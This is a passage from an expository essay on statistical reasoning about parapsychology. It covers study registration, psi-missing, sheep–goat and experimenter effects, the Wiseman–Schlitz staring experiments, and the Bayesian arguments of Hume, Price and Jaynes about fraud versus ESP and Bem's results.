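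They urge caution about the comparison. Nobody assigned studies at random to the two groups, so researchers who register may also run better or larger experiments, or have fewer opportunities to cheat. The registry is also incomplete. Of its 53 confirmatory studies, 15 had no results that Wiseman and Watt could use, including eight not yet reported and five abandoned. These missing studies are probably not enough to explain the difference. Even if they had tested as many hypotheses each as the others did, and all of those had succeeded, the success rate for registered studies would be only about 40 per cent.

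Wiseman and Watt set up the comparison and also decided what counted as a hypothesis, and they at first disagreed about roughly 15 per cent of the papers. They describe all their analyses as exploratory, so this evidence for registration does not come from a registered test.

Psychologists have made similar comparisons in their own field. Wiseman and Watt list four, by teams led by Schäfer, Scheel, Toth and van den Akker. The teams counted results differently, so the percentages in the table are only roughly comparable.

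| Comparison | Positive results with registration | Positive results without |
|---|---|---|
| Parapsychology, *European Journal of Parapsychology*, 1976–1992 | 8.4% | 28.4% |
| Parapsychology, Koestler registry, 2012–2025 | 16% | 46.6% |
| Psychology, Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019 | 64% | 79% |
| Psychology, Scheel and colleagues, 2021 | 44% | 96% |
| Psychology, Toth and colleagues, 2021 | 48% | 66% |
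| Psychology, van den Akker and colleagues, 2024 | about 68% | about 68% |

Van den Akker's team, the only one that found no difference, looked only at studies on registries where the plans get little scrutiny. Wiseman and Watt suspect that registration works only if somebody checks the plan and makes it hard to hide. This is plausible, but a single exception is weak evidence for it. Checking a plan also does not ensure that researchers follow it. In medicine, where registration is much older, the main outcome in the published paper differs at least slightly from the one in the plan in about a third of registered trials.

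### Parapsychology as a control group

Parapsychologists have complained that they follow the usual scientific rules and still get ignored. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was willing to believe that they follow the rules, and thought this showed that the usual statistical methods are weak enough to sustain a whole field with no subject matter. Allan Crossman called parapsychology the control group for science, and Slate Star Codex developed the comparison in detail.

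In a drug trial, some patients take a placebo, and their recovery rate shows how many patients would have recovered without the drug. A control group for science would be a community of researchers who sincerely study something that does not exist, using the same methods as other scientists. The share of positive results they published would show how often those methods produce evidence for an effect that isn't real. Nobody could set up such a community on purpose, but if psi does not exist, parapsychologists have been one for over a century.

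On this view, the 46.6 per cent in Wiseman and Watt's comparison measures how often unregistered research supports a false hypothesis. Luck alone would give about 5 per cent, and the rest would come from selective publication, flexible analysis and poorly controlled experiments. This should alarm psychologists, many of whom work in much the same way.

The comparison is also somewhat reassuring for psychologists. With registration, the share of positive results falls to between 8 and 16 per cent in parapsychology but stays between 44 and 68 per cent in psychology. Some of this difference may come from psychologists testing safe hypotheses, but it would be surprising if most of their registered positive results were false positives, as the argument supposes psi results to be.

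A control group should differ from the treated group in only one respect, but parapsychologists differ from other scientists in several. A biologist who gives up a theory still has living things to study, while a parapsychologist who gives up psi may have no subject left, and so has a stronger motive to find it. That motive would raise the rate of false positives in parapsychology above the rate in other fields. Pressure from critics could have lowered it, because it led parapsychologists to automate their experiments, hide targets from the experimenter and publish failures earlier than most psychologists did. Nobody knows which influence is stronger, so the 46.6 per cent is at best a rough guide to how other fields perform.

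Proponents' more basic objection is that the argument assumes the point in dispute. If parapsychologists use accepted methods and get positive results, one could just as well conclude that psi exists. Someone who calls the results false because psi is impossible, and then uses them to show that the methods are unreliable, has learned nothing about psi from the experiments.

The objection is correct about the argument as Crossman and Alexander put it. But a weaker version does not assume that psi is unreal. Either some of the positive results are due to psi, or ordinary methods can produce a large literature about nothing. Both possibilities matter, and experiments can help decide between them. Kekecs and colleagues call the second the *pure bias theory* and point out that it can be tested. If bias alone produced the positive results, those results should disappear once researchers close off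 the known sources of bias. An excess of hits in the Transparent Psi Project would have counted against the theory, but there was none. Kekecs had told Gelman beforehand that if there was no effect, the psi literature could serve as a case study of bias "in its purest form".

One experiment cannot establish the theory for the whole field, and Kekecs and colleagues say that their result does not rule out ESP. Watt's two registered ganzfeld trials, with 94 hits in 300 sessions, fit the theory less well, as does the Koestler registry's 16 per cent, which is about three times what chance would give if the hypotheses were independent. Wiseman and Watt note that registered experiments can still suffer from sensory leakage or poor randomisation, which are much older explanations for an excess of hits. Still, the share of positive results fell sharply in both comparisons when researchers committed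 to a plan, and Bem's best-supported effect vanished under the strictest conditions anyone had tried. A proponent who accepts the unregistered results as evidence of psi needs to explain why fixing the plan in advance should weaken it.

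## When failures can be explained away

Parapsychologists have proposed several reasons why an experiment might fail even if psi exists. The subjects may have used psi to avoid the targets, not believed in it, or lost the ability as the experiment went on, or the wrong person may have run the sessions. Alcock objects that these are arbitrary labels that researchers attach to failures after seeing them. Most of the ideas did begin that way, but some parapsychologists went on to make predictions from them, and testing those predictions is a better way to judge the ideas than looking at how they began.

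### Scoring below chance

Someone who uses ESP to avoid a target will score below chance, so parapsychologists count a significantly low score as evidence of psi and call it *psi-missing*. According to the *psi-missing* entry in The Skeptic's Dictionary, Rhine claimed that people who disliked him guessed wrong on purpose to spite him.

If a researcher tests for high scores at the 0.05 level but would have reported a score equally far below chance as psi-missing, they have a 10 per cent chance of finding psi where there is none, unless the p-value counts both directions.

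A researcher can also predict a low score. The physicist Helmut Schmidt asked people to influence a ring of lamps that lit up clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on a generator driven by radioactive decay. In a pilot study of 27,648 trials, they scored below chance by an almost significant margin. According to the Society for Psychical Research, Schmidt then predicted negative scores for his next experiment and recruited people who had scored low in the pilot. If their low scores had been luck, their new scores should have been close to chance. They scored low again, this time significantly. One such result could still be a fluke or a fault in the machine, but Schmidt had predicted the direction beforehand.

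### What a principle has to risk

The *Bayes factor* shows why this matters. It is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose somebody makes 100 guesses, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, and compare three claims about psi with the hypothesis of pure guessing:

- Psi raises the hit rate to 60 per cent.
- Psi either raises the hit rate to 60 per cent or lowers it to 40, and both are equally likely beforehand.
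- Psi may help, hinder or do nothing, and the resulting scores are spread exactly as they would be by guessing.

Under the first claim, each hit is 1.2 times as probable as it would be by guessing (0.6 ÷ 0.5), and each miss is 0.8 times as probable (0.4 ÷ 0.5). For 60 hits and 40 misses, the Bayes factor is therefore 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5.

| Hits in 100 | "60 per cent" | "60 or 40 per cent" | "Anything guessing would give" |
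|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.002 | 3.7 | 1 |

The second claim, which allows for psi-missing, gets only half as much support from a high score because it also allows for a low one. But a score near 50 still counts against it, so psi-missing is testable as long as its supporters accept such scores as evidence.

Every result gives the third claim a Bayes factor of 1, so none can support it. Hardly anyone would defend the claim in those words, but people arrive at it gradually, by explaining a low score as psi-missing and then finding another reason for a score of 50.

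A claim gains much more support if its proponents correctly predict who will score high and who will score low. Suppose two people make 100 guesses each, and one gets 60 hits and the other 40. The "60 or 40" claim, applied to each person separately, has a Bayes factor of about 14 over guessing. A correct prediction of which person would score high and which low would have a Bayes factor of about 56. If the prediction had been reversed, the data would be about 200,000 times more probable under guessing.

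### Believers and disbelievers

The psychologist Gertrude Schmeidler made this kind of prediction. From 1942 she asked students and psychologists at Harvard whether they believed in ESP before they guessed the order of cards in another room. She called believers sheep and disbelievers goats. Psi Encyclopedia's *Gertrude Schmeidler* reports that in her first experiment 46 sheep averaged 5.31 hits per pack, where chance gives 5 (p = 0.001), while the goats scored below chance. Fourteen more experiments up to 1951 gave similar results. Any such difference is now called the *sheep–goat effect*.

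Schmeidler asked about belief before testing, so she could not sort people into sheep and goats to suit their scores. Other researchers looked for the same difference. By the late 1970s, Palmer had reviewed 24 experiments, and the sheep had outscored the goats in 19 of them, according to Psi Encyclopedia's *Sheep-Goat Effect*. If there were no real difference and researchers had reported every experiment, the sheep would come out ahead in at least 19 of 24 about once in 300 times.

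In 1993 Tony Lawrence pooled 73 studies, containing 685,000 guesses, and found a tiny but highly significant difference between the scores of believers and disbelievers in ESP. Storm and Tressoldi later pooled 49 studies published between 1994 and 2015. They found a difference of about the same size, but it was barely significant (p = 0.047, counting only the predicted direction). Several recent experiments have found no sheep–goat effect.

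The sheep-goat effect has the best record of any of the principles, and sensory leakage does not explain all of it. Believers (the "sheep") may look harder for clues, which would raise their scores, but it is hard to see how a clue would push disbelievers (the "goats") below chance. As Steinkamp pointed out, however, Lawrence did not report whether the difference came from high-scoring sheep or low-scoring goats. Selective publication could produce either. Researchers have also defined belief in at least four ways, from accepting that ESP is possible in the experiment to expecting a good score oneself. A researcher who recorded several of these could report only the one that produced an effect, although Lawrence found that the size of the effect did not depend on the definition.

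Palmer thought that sheep and goats both use psi to prove themselves right. If so, changing what a hit would prove should change their scores. In 1981 B. E. Lovitts told some participants that the test was meant to demonstrate ESP, and others that subliminal perception might explain ESP in an ordinary way. In the second group, the usual pattern of scores for sheep and goats reversed. This was impressive support for Palmer's theory, because few people would have predicted the reversal without it. But when Lawrence told people outright that his test was meant to prove or to disprove ESP, he did not find the same reversal.

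### Scores that fade

Parapsychologists use the term *decline effect* when a gifted subject loses the ability, when hits become rarer towards the end of a session, or when a successful experiment stops working for other people who repeat it. Rhine paid particular attention to the record sheets, on which hits were often more common in the upper left quarter than in the lower right. Researchers could have gone on predicting this quite specific pattern, but Alcock says it quietly disappeared from the field.

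The most obvious ordinary cause of declining scores is *regression to the mean*, in which an unusually high score tends to be followed by a more typical one. If 100 people without ESP each guess four of Rhine's packs, they will average about 20 hits, but the best of them will usually get about 30. On a second test, that person will probably score closer to 20 and seem to have lost a gift. Psi Encyclopedia's *Decline Effect in Parapsychology* gives this explanation and another, that scores fell as critics and experimenters found and removed faults in the experiments. The Center for Inquiry account of Duke fits the second explanation, since it reports that high scorers became hard to find after the laboratory tightened its procedures.

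Rabeyron treats the fading of results as a property of psi. He compares repeating an experiment to a comedian telling the same joke twice, and says that some researchers deliberately switch to new experiments before the old ones stop working. If he is right, new experiments should succeed more often than repetitions. But luck and error would produce much the same pattern, so the Bayes factor between the two explanations is close to 1, and a failed repetition gives no reason to prefer Rabeyron's.

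### Who runs the experiment

The most troublesome principle is that results depend on the experimenter. Palmer writes in Psi Encyclopedia's *Experimenter Effects in Psi Research* that the lead researcher's identity is probably the best single predictor of a psi experiment's outcome. Parker's 1977 doctoral thesis, *Experimenter Effects in ESP Research*, had already suggested that most ESP findings, and perhaps all of them, depended on the experimenter.

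An experimenter's expectations can affect ordinary psychological results, such as how people interpret inkblots. This should not happen in a psi experiment. A friendly experimenter may make subjects try harder, but that does not help anyone name a hidden card. If scores still depend on the experimenter, then either some experimenters encourage psi, or some let information leak, make errors, or cheat, as Soal did.

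Proponents have two explanations of their own. One is that some experimenters put people at ease. Roe (2017) describes an early study with schoolchildren in which a colleague persuaded the reserved Pratt to chat with them, and their scores rose. The other is that the experimenter's own psi produces the results. Researchers have tested both ideas, with mixed results:

- In 1953 Donald West and G. W. Fisk posted sealed packs of cards to people who guessed the order. People scored well above chance on the packs that Fisk had prepared and at chance on West's. Fisk already had a reputation for getting results and West for not getting them.
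- Taddonio told some student experimenters to expect high scores and others to expect low ones. Scores went the expected way in both of two studies, but one study had only two experimenters, so any difference between those two people could have caused it.
- Watt and a colleague, Brady, told participants that the experimenter had previously had good results, or poor ones. It made no difference.
- Watt and Ramakers used a questionnaire to divide 14 experimenters into believers and disbelievers. The believers' participants scored above chance and the others did not.
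- Bierman noticed that two researchers had tested whether rats could influence a random generator, and that the scores had risen in one study and declined in the other. He suspected the researchers, so he ran the generator twice without any rats and sent each of them one set of results to look at. He predicted that each would see the earlier pattern again. Both sets declined slightly.

Bierman made the boldest of these predictions, and it failed. Researchers have also tried to find out what successful experimenters are like. Students who watched videotapes of experimenters rated the successful ones as less tense than the unsuccessful ones. In a repeat of the study with some of the same tapes, other students rated the successful experimenters as more nervous.

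### Wiseman and Schlitz on the feeling of being stared at

In the early 1990s, Wiseman tested in the laboratory whether people can sense that someone is staring at them and found no effect, while Marilyn Schlitz, a proponent of psychic phenomena, did find one. Their paper *Experimenter Effects and the Remote Detection of Staring* describes the experiment they then ran together in October 1995 at Wiseman's laboratory in Hertfordshire.

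Each participant sat alone with electrodes on two fingers, which measured changes in the skin that accompany arousal. The experimenter sat in a room about 20 metres away, with a video screen showing the participant. The experimenter stared at the image in half of the 32 half-minute trials and looked away in the other half, in a random order that neither person knew beforehand. Wiseman and Schlitz each tested 16 participants, using the same equipment and procedure.

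Schlitz's participants reacted significantly differently when she was staring at them (p = 0.04), and Wiseman's did not (p = 0.64). But one p-value can fall below 0.05 and another above it even when the groups differ little. When Wiseman and Schlitz compared the two groups directly, the difference was not significant (p = 0.17). Schlitz's participants also expressed somewhat more belief in psi, perhaps because of how she had welcomed them.

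A second study at Schlitz's laboratory gave the same pattern. Each experimenter tested 35 participants, and the p-values were 0.05 for Schlitz and 0.69 for Wiseman. By then, anyone who believed in experimenter effects could have predicted this pattern. However, Palmer says, citing a message from Schlitz, that it is unclear whether her participants' reactions went in the same direction as in the first study. If they went the other way, the second study did not repeat the first.

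The Center for Inquiry (2000) remarked that an experimenter who somehow controlled the outcome would be at least as mysterious as the staring effect. Watt (2005) looked for a more ordinary explanation by interviewing Schlitz and Wiseman, separately and then together, about how each ran a session.

The third study, *Of two minds* (Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues, 2006), was published in a mainstream psychology journal and separated the greeting from the staring. For each of 100 participants in California, sealed envelopes determined which experimenter would greet the person and which would stare. If Schlitz's earlier results came from her manner, the people she greeted should have reacted to staring. If they came from something she did while staring, the people she stared at should have reacted.

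According to the Parapsychological Association's *Proceedings of Presented Papers* (2005), neither the greeter (p = 0.50) nor the starer (p = 0.64) made a significant difference, and there was no significant effect even when Schlitz did both jobs (p = 0.87). That last group had only 25 participants, so it alone could easily have missed a real effect. But Schlitz greeted about 50 people and stared at 50, enough to detect an effect as large as her earlier ones, from either greeting or staring, nearly four times out of five.

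The researchers offered two explanations for the failure. The earlier results may have come from luck or an unnoticed fault, since the equipment and the protection against leakage had improved since then. Or the effect may have been real, and something such as the experimenters' boredom spoiled it this time. The researchers did not choose between these explanations, and predicted that readers would pick the one that fit what they already believed.

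Palmer suggested a third explanation, that Wiseman's negative psi had cancelled Schlitz's positive psi because he was more involved in her sessions than before. This would account for all three studies, but the first two had not shown that Wiseman had a negative influence, since his own participants had scored at chance. In the sessions where Schlitz did both jobs, Wiseman only opened envelopes with her. Two influences that cancel would also produce the same scores as no influence, so the result cannot support Palmer's explanation. For a result to support it, Palmer would need to say in advance when Wiseman will cancel an effect.

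### Testing unconscious belief

Schlitz continued to make predictions about belief. In two studies she had used questionnaires to ask experimenters and participants about their beliefs, but people may not know or admit what they really think. In *Examining implicit beliefs in a replication attempt of a time-reversed priming task*, Schlitz and Delorme (2021) therefore used the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words such as "psychic" with "good" or "bad". Each of 32 experimenters recruited 12 participants for an online version of Bem's experiment in which a pleasant or unpleasant word appears after the person has judged a picture.

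They registered four hypotheses. The main one was that people would respond faster when the later word matched the picture. Only 45 per cent of participants did, or 43 per cent in an analysis that excluded more slow answers. In a test that counts effects in both directions, the 43 per cent would just qualify as significant psi-missing, but the 45 per cent would not. Participants' unconscious belief made no difference. The experimenters' belief, alone or combined with the participants', had a significant effect in some analyses but not in others.

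Schlitz and Delorme called this a failure to replicate Bem. They suggested possible reasons, including that nobody had checked whether the online participants were paying attention, and recommended choosing people with a talent for the task in future. These are sensible ideas for another experiment, but they would be stronger if the registered plan had included a prediction that online participants would fail.

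### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins studied a dispute in physics in which neither side could show that the other's experiments were bad. Around 1970 Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravitational waves, but other physicists built detectors and found none. To know whose detector worked, they had to know whether there were waves to detect, and they needed a working detector to find that out. Collins called this circle the *experimenter's regress*. Scientists can usually avoid it because they already know what the right answer is. If a student finds that water boils at 60 degrees at sea level, for example, they know the student has made a mistake.

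In parapsychology, the two sides disagree about what the right answer is. If Schlitz finds an effect and Wiseman does not, a proponent can say that Wiseman lacks whatever it takes to elicit the effect, and a critic can say that Schlitz's controls missed something. Both are judging the experiment by its result. Coelho (2005), in *Constructing Parapsychology*, found something similar when she interviewed 20 experimental parapsychologists. They tended to describe psi as elusive by nature, which makes a failed experiment seem expected.

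Physicists can partly escape the circle by feeding a known signal into a detector to see whether it registers. Parapsychologists have no known source of psi, so they cannot do this, but they can ask both sides to judge a design before there are any data. The physicist Stanley Jeffers did so when he tested whether people could mentally alter the pattern light makes after passing through narrow slits. Jahn, whose generator experiments had inspired the test, agreed that the same influence should appear there. Alcock raised objections, Jeffers changed the design to meet them, and Alcock accepted that he would have no methodological grounds for rejecting a positive result.

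Jeffers found no effect at his own university. A version at Jahn's laboratory gave a borderline result (p = 0.05), which Jeffers did not find convincing. Alcock says that parapsychologists then largely ignored the work. So an agreement made in advance doesn't force anyone to accept the result, but it does change what the losing side has to argue. Because proponents had approved the method of the Transparent Psi Project, a proponent could no longer say that sceptics had botched the design, and would have to name some condition that the whole panel had overlooked, which someone could then test.

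Critics who reject a positive result from an agreed design should also have to name the fault and say how to check for it. Rabeyron complains that ganzfeld researchers agreed a protocol with sceptics, got significant results, and then faced new demands. The complaint is partly fair, although the agreement had also called for results from more investigators.

Agreement doesn't help if the experimenter's own mind might be producing the scores, as Rabeyron fears. He suggests that parapsychologists stop using standard experiments to try to prove that psi exists.

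## How much evidence an improbable claim needs

Suppose both sides agree on a design, run the experiment and get a high score. The Bayes factor measures how far the score should shift a reader's opinion of psi. The reader's final opinion also depends on the *prior probability*, which is how probable they thought psi was before seeing the data. Edgeworth started from an even chance that something besides luck was at work. Many scientists have started much lower, and some have concluded that no score could persuade them.

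### Fraud or ESP

The philosopher David Hume set out the reasoning in a 1748 essay on miracles. He argued that our belief in a law of nature rests on a vast amount of consistent experience, whereas we know that witnesses sometimes lie or make mistakes. He concluded that someone who hears of a miracle should believe the witness only if a false report would be "more miraculous" than the miracle itself.

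George Price applied this to ESP in his 1955 article in *Science*. He had believed in ESP until he read Hume, according to Time's *Challenge to Psi*. He accepted that luck could not explain the best results, and he did not think that honest mistakes explained all of them. He wrote that the rest depended on "deliberate fraud or mildly abnormal mental conditions".

Price preferred fraud to ESP as an explanation of the results that existed in 1955, but he did not say that he always would. He asked for one experiment that readers would not have to take on faith, supervised by a committee made up mostly of sceptics. In *Where Is the Definitive Experiment?*, Price (1956) repeated that an adequate experiment would impress him and proposed a committee of seven parapsychologists and eight sceptics.

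*Science* printed four replies in January 1956. In *Comments on "Science and the Supernatural"*, Rhine (1956) agreed with Price that ESP contradicts the view that physical laws explain everything about people, and concluded that this view was wrong. He wrote that nobody had ever confirmed it as a universal law and that a single well-established exception would refute it. His logic was right, but Price's complaint was that nobody had established such an exception.

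The psychologist Paul Meehl and the philosopher Michael Scriven, who had read a draft of Price's article, said in *Compatibility of Science and ESP* (1956) that his argument assumed both that ESP is incompatible with modern science and that modern science is complete and correct. They compared him to someone who called the physicists Michelson and Morley liars because their 1887 experiment contradicted the theory of the time. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because other physicists could build the same apparatus and check the result.

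Meehl and Scriven also thought the committee was pointless. They said that by Price's own rule we should believe that its members were lying rather than believe in ESP. Price answered that they should then have asked for a bigger committee. His argument was stronger, since each extra member makes a conspiracy less likely, and eventually less likely than ESP.

Rhine and Soal both declined the test. Rhine (1956), in *The Experiment Should Fit the Hypothesis*, had no objection to its physical arrangements, but said that ESP does not work on demand, so a failure "would prove nothing at all". In an editorial in the same issue, the journal's acting editor, Dael Wolfle, pointed out that nobody can summon a rainbow or an earthquake either. Scientists study them by being patient, he argued, and if ESP is real, it should turn up after a reasonable number of attempts, even under conditions that exclude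 fraud. Wolfle also corrected Price, writing that a conflict with accepted science makes ESP highly improbable but not false.

When Soal complained of unsupported conjecture, Price quoted Soal's own 1947 remarks about the marvels Americans reported. Soal had written that when such things seem to happen in England, "they are quickly exposed as frauds or conjuring tricks".

In *Apology to Rhine and Soal*, Price (1972) said that letters from Rhine had convinced him he had been "highly unfair" to Rhine, and that he suspected he had been equally unfair to Soal. Within a few years other researchers showed that Soal had altered his records, so Price had withdrawn the one accusation that turned out to be right. He still had a reason to apologise, because an argument that fraud is likelier than ESP applies to every experimenter with a striking result and gives no evidence that any particular one cheated.

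### Mrs Stewart's 9,410 hits

The physicist E. T. Jaynes turned Hume's comparison into a calculation in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability. Gloria Stewart was Soal's other star subject. By Jaynes's figures, which cover more guesses than some accounts, she had 9,410 hits in 37,100 trials. The number expected by chance was 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77, so her score was about 25.8 standard deviations too high.

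Jaynes first compared two hypotheses. Under the first, the subject was guessing and her expected hit rate was 20 per cent. Under the second, ESP raised it to 25.36 per cent, the rate she achieved. The data are about 10¹³⁶ times more probable under the second. If these were the only possibilities, almost any reader would have to believe in ESP, even one who gave it a very small prior probability.

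But they are not the only possibilities. Jaynes added the other ways in which such a report could come about, including recording errors, a little mirror that the experimenters failed to notice, leaving out Mrs Stewart's bad days, and outright invention. He called all of these "deception", even when nobody meant to deceive. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of ESP after the data as

Suppose that chance, deception and ESP are the only possible explanations for an experiment's results. To find the probability of ESP given the data, multiply the prior probability of ESP by the probability of the data if ESP is real, then divide by the sum of the same product for all three explanations.

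The product for chance is so tiny that it drops out. Suppose that deception would produce the data about as easily as ESP would. The probability of the data is then the same in each remaining product and cancels, which leaves

prior of ESP ÷ (prior of deception + prior of ESP).

The formula no longer contains the score. Suppose a reader gives deception a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 and ESP 1 in 100 million, and thinks both predict the data equally well. The table shows this reader's opinion after results of increasing strength.

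| How many times more probable the data are under deception or ESP than under chance | Chance | Deception | ESP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 99.99% | 0.01% | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | about 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 50% | 50% | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 million | 1% | 99% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10¹³⁶ (Mrs Stewart) | practically 0 | 99.99% | about 1 in 10,000 |

The data raise the probability a reader assigns to ESP by a factor of ten thousand, but never above 1 in 10,000. Once luck has been ruled out, more hits of the same kind add nothing, because they don't change the ratio between the probabilities of deception and ESP. Jaynes concluded that sensational reports are self-defeating, since they mainly persuade readers that something went wrong.

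A prior of 1 in 10,000 for deception is generous to the experimenter, since Jaynes's category includes honest mistakes as well as fraud. If the prior were 2 per cent, about the share of scientists who admit faking data, the probability of ESP could not rise above 1 in 2 million.

Jaynes said that proponents would persuade scientists only by making the combined probability of every kind of deception lower than that of ESP. In the example, it would have to fall from 1 in 10,000 to less than 1 in 100 million. One team could hardly achieve that by adding precautions, but independent teams might. If two unconnected teams each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being deceived, the chance that both are deceived is 1 in 100 million, the same as the prior probability of ESP. A third successful team would make ESP ten thousand times more probable than deception.

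This works only if the teams share no fault and nobody has hidden the failures of other teams. Under those conditions, it is the best argument for having many laboratories repeat an experiment. Soal made this argument in his reply to Price, writing that once enough competent experimenters reported high scorers, the idea of collusion would become "as extinct as the dodo".

Evidence can also change the ratio directly if deception and ESP predict different things. Deception would explain the signs of tampering that Scott and Markwick found in Soal's records, but ESP would not. The total number of hits could not distinguish the two explanations because either could have produced it.

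Jaynes thought that disbelievers are sometimes wrong. He and G. L. Bretthorst developed a method of analysing signals that improved on the standard one by orders of magnitude. Colleagues did not believe them, although Jaynes thought they would have accepted a claim of a 50 per cent improvement at once. The colleagues were following the same reasoning as in the table, since exaggeration was more common than improvement by orders of magnitude. Jaynes and Bretthorst won them over by giving away the computer programs, so that doubters could try the method on data they chose themselves. Parapsychologists have no experiment that they can give doubters to try with the same confidence.

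### What Bem's first experiment is worth

Fraud aside, readers disagreed about how strongly Bem's results favoured psi over chance. His students found the erotic picture in 828 of 1,560 trials, with a p-value of about 0.01. The Bayes factor is much smaller than the odds of a hundred to one that a reader might infer from that p-value.

If only chance is at work, the probability of getting exactly 828 hits is about 1 in 950. The probability if psi exists depends on what hit rates psi might produce. If every rate from 50 to 100 per cent is equally likely, then every total from 780 to 1,560 is about equally likely too, and 828 has a probability of about 1 in 790. The Bayes factor is 950 ÷ 790, or about 1.2, so the data barely favour psi.

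The reason is that this version of psi mostly predicts far more hits than Bem got. A more modest version does better:

| What psi is supposed to do | Bayes factor for psi over chance |
|---|---|
| Produce any hit rate from 50 to 100 per cent, all equally likely | 1.2 |
| Produce effects spread as Wagenmakers and colleagues assumed | 1.6 |
| Produce effects spread as Bem, Utts and Johnson assumed | 4.9 |
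| Produce any hit rate from 50 to 60 per cent, all equally likely | 6.0 |
| Produce exactly the hit rate that Bem found | 19 |

The last row is not a fair test, because its hypothesis was chosen after the result was known. It is still useful as an upper limit, since 828 hits cannot give any claim about a constant hit rate more support than this.

The second and third rows come from an exchange in the journal that published Bem's paper, and use each student's score instead of the total number of hits. Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011), in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, calculated a Bayes factor for each experiment and found evidence hardly worth mentioning in almost all of them. They also objected that Bem had tried five kinds of picture in the first experiment and only one had worked. With five tries, luck gives at least one p-value of 0.01 or lower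 about 5 per cent of the time.

Bem, Utts and Johnson replied in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?* that their critics had assumed absurdly large effects. The critics had assigned a 57 per cent probability to effects of 0.8 or more, which psychologists call large, and 6 per cent to effects above 10. Effects in psychology are typically 0.2 to 0.3, about the same as those reported in earlier psi experiments. Bem and colleagues assumed instead that, if psi exists, the effect has a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than 0.5 in either direction. Under this assumption, the nine experiments combined gave a Bayes factor of 13,669 in favour of psi, whereas the critics' assumption gave 0.632, slightly in favour of chance.

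Bem and colleagues had the stronger argument about effect sizes. Nobody who had read the earlier experiments expected an effect of 10, and giving weight to such a wide range of effects favours the chance explanation almost automatically. *Why Bayesian Psychologists Should Change the Way They Use the Bayes Factor* (2016) supports their complaint, criticising researchers for failing to build what they already know into the assumptions behind their calculations.

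The factor of 13,669 is not evidence that strong for psi, because it compares psi only with chance. Flexible analysis and stopping data collection when the results look favorable would also produce a string of small positive effects. By Jaynes's reasoning, once luck is excluded, the conclusion depends on whether psi or bias was more probable beforehand, and bias is common in psychology. Multiplying the nine results together does not help, because one researcher's habits could have affected all of them.

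Assumptions matter much less when an experiment is large and well controlled. The Transparent Psi Project's results are about 10³³ times more probable under chance than under Bem's hit rate, enough to outweigh almost any believer's prior.

### The argument from physics

Most people who give psi a very low prior do so because they think it conflicts with physics. Price listed eight such conflicts, and Meehl and Scriven rejected seven of them. For example, Price said that distance did not weaken ESP. Meehl and Scriven replied that nobody knows how strong a signal ESP needs, so the signal might weaken a great deal and still get through. Price also said that shielding did not block ESP, and they answered that experimenters had tried only shields against electromagnetic radiation. They agreed with him that physics could not currently explain the eighth, precognition.

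These replies show that ESP does not contradict any particular law, as long as no one specifies how it works. An unknown signal of unknown strength that passes through every shield so far tried is compatible with nearly everything, so it predicts very little. Precognition is harder to defend this way because it requires an effect to come before its cause, whatever carries the signal.

Etzel Cardeña, a parapsychologist at Lund University, published the most prominent recent defence of the field in *American Psychologist* in 2018. According to *Parapsychology has been unfairly sidelined, claims a new review of the field* (Fradera, 2018), he reported small positive effects in most kinds of experiment, from about 0.02 in card guessing to about 0.14 in the ganzfeld. He thought that the similar results across different methods, and over decades of improving controls, were hard to dismiss. He also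 argued that modern physics leaves room for psychic effects, citing the ideas that distant particles can remain connected, that properties may be indefinite until someone measures them, and that past and future may in some sense exist together.

The physics supports the claim less than it seems to. Measurements on entangled particles agree in ways that ordinary causes cannot explain, but physicists have shown that nobody can use entanglement alone to send a message, which is what a ganzfeld receiver would need. Wagenmakers and colleagues add that a claim can be consistent with physics and still be false. Cardeña's ideas may justify a somewhat higher prior than a claim that flatly contradicted physics would deserve, but they do not predict a hit rate of 32 per cent or any other figure.

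The psychologists Arthur Reber and James Alcock answered Cardeña in 2019 with *Searching for the Impossible*. They argued that psi cannot be real because it conflicts with basic principles of physics, so any data that seem to show it must be wrong. They invoked Hume and did not look for faults in the experiments Cardeña had reviewed.

Andrew Westcombe, George Williams and Bernard Carr replied to Reber and Alcock in the Journal of Scientific Exploration, and Williams objected to the idea that scientists should ignore the data. Part of Reber and Alcock's position is defensible, because a reader can doubt an experiment without having found its flaw, and it took decades to find what was wrong with Soal's. But Hume asked people to compare two improbabilities, and Reber and Alcock considered only one of them. Someone who calls an effect impossible gives it a prior of zero, which stays zero when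 multiplied by any Bayes factor. As Bem and colleagues point out, no finite amount of data could then change that person's mind.

Alcock had not always argued this way. He approved Jeffers's design in advance, which would have had little point if he already knew that a positive result must be wrong. Zetetic Scholar's editor argued that scepticism means doubt, and that people who deny a claim should not call themselves sceptics. He agreed that a more extraordinary claim puts a heavier burden of proof on the person who makes it, but someone who says that psi is impossible is also making a claim.

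### Where a low prior can come from

Experience gives us the best grounds for calling a claim improbable. A writer in Skeptical Inquirer argued in 1978 that certain principles, such as that nobody can know about a distant event without some sensory contact with it, rest on so many observations that only overwhelming evidence should make us abandon them. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can read minds at will, but a weaker reason to doubt that people score three more hits per hundred trials than chance predicts, since nobody would notice so small an effect in daily life.

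Casinos would notice psi, however. Wagenmakers and colleagues imagine a gambler who foresees the colour in French roulette 53.1 per cent of the time, the hit rate in Bem's first experiment. The wheel has 18 red numbers, 18 black ones and a zero that favours the house. Starting with €100 and betting €10 each time, the gambler has a 48.6 per cent chance of reaching €1 million before going broke, compared with almost no chance without psi. If gamblers in general were right only 51 per cent of the time, the zero would still give the house an advantage, but its share of the money staked on colours would fall from 2.7 per cent to about 0.8 per cent.

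Proponents can reply that Bem found his effect only with erotic pictures, and that Rhine never claimed people could use ESP on demand. These are fair answers to the gambler's story, but they narrow the claim, and proponents still have to explain why an ability that helps people find erotic pictures does not help them win money.

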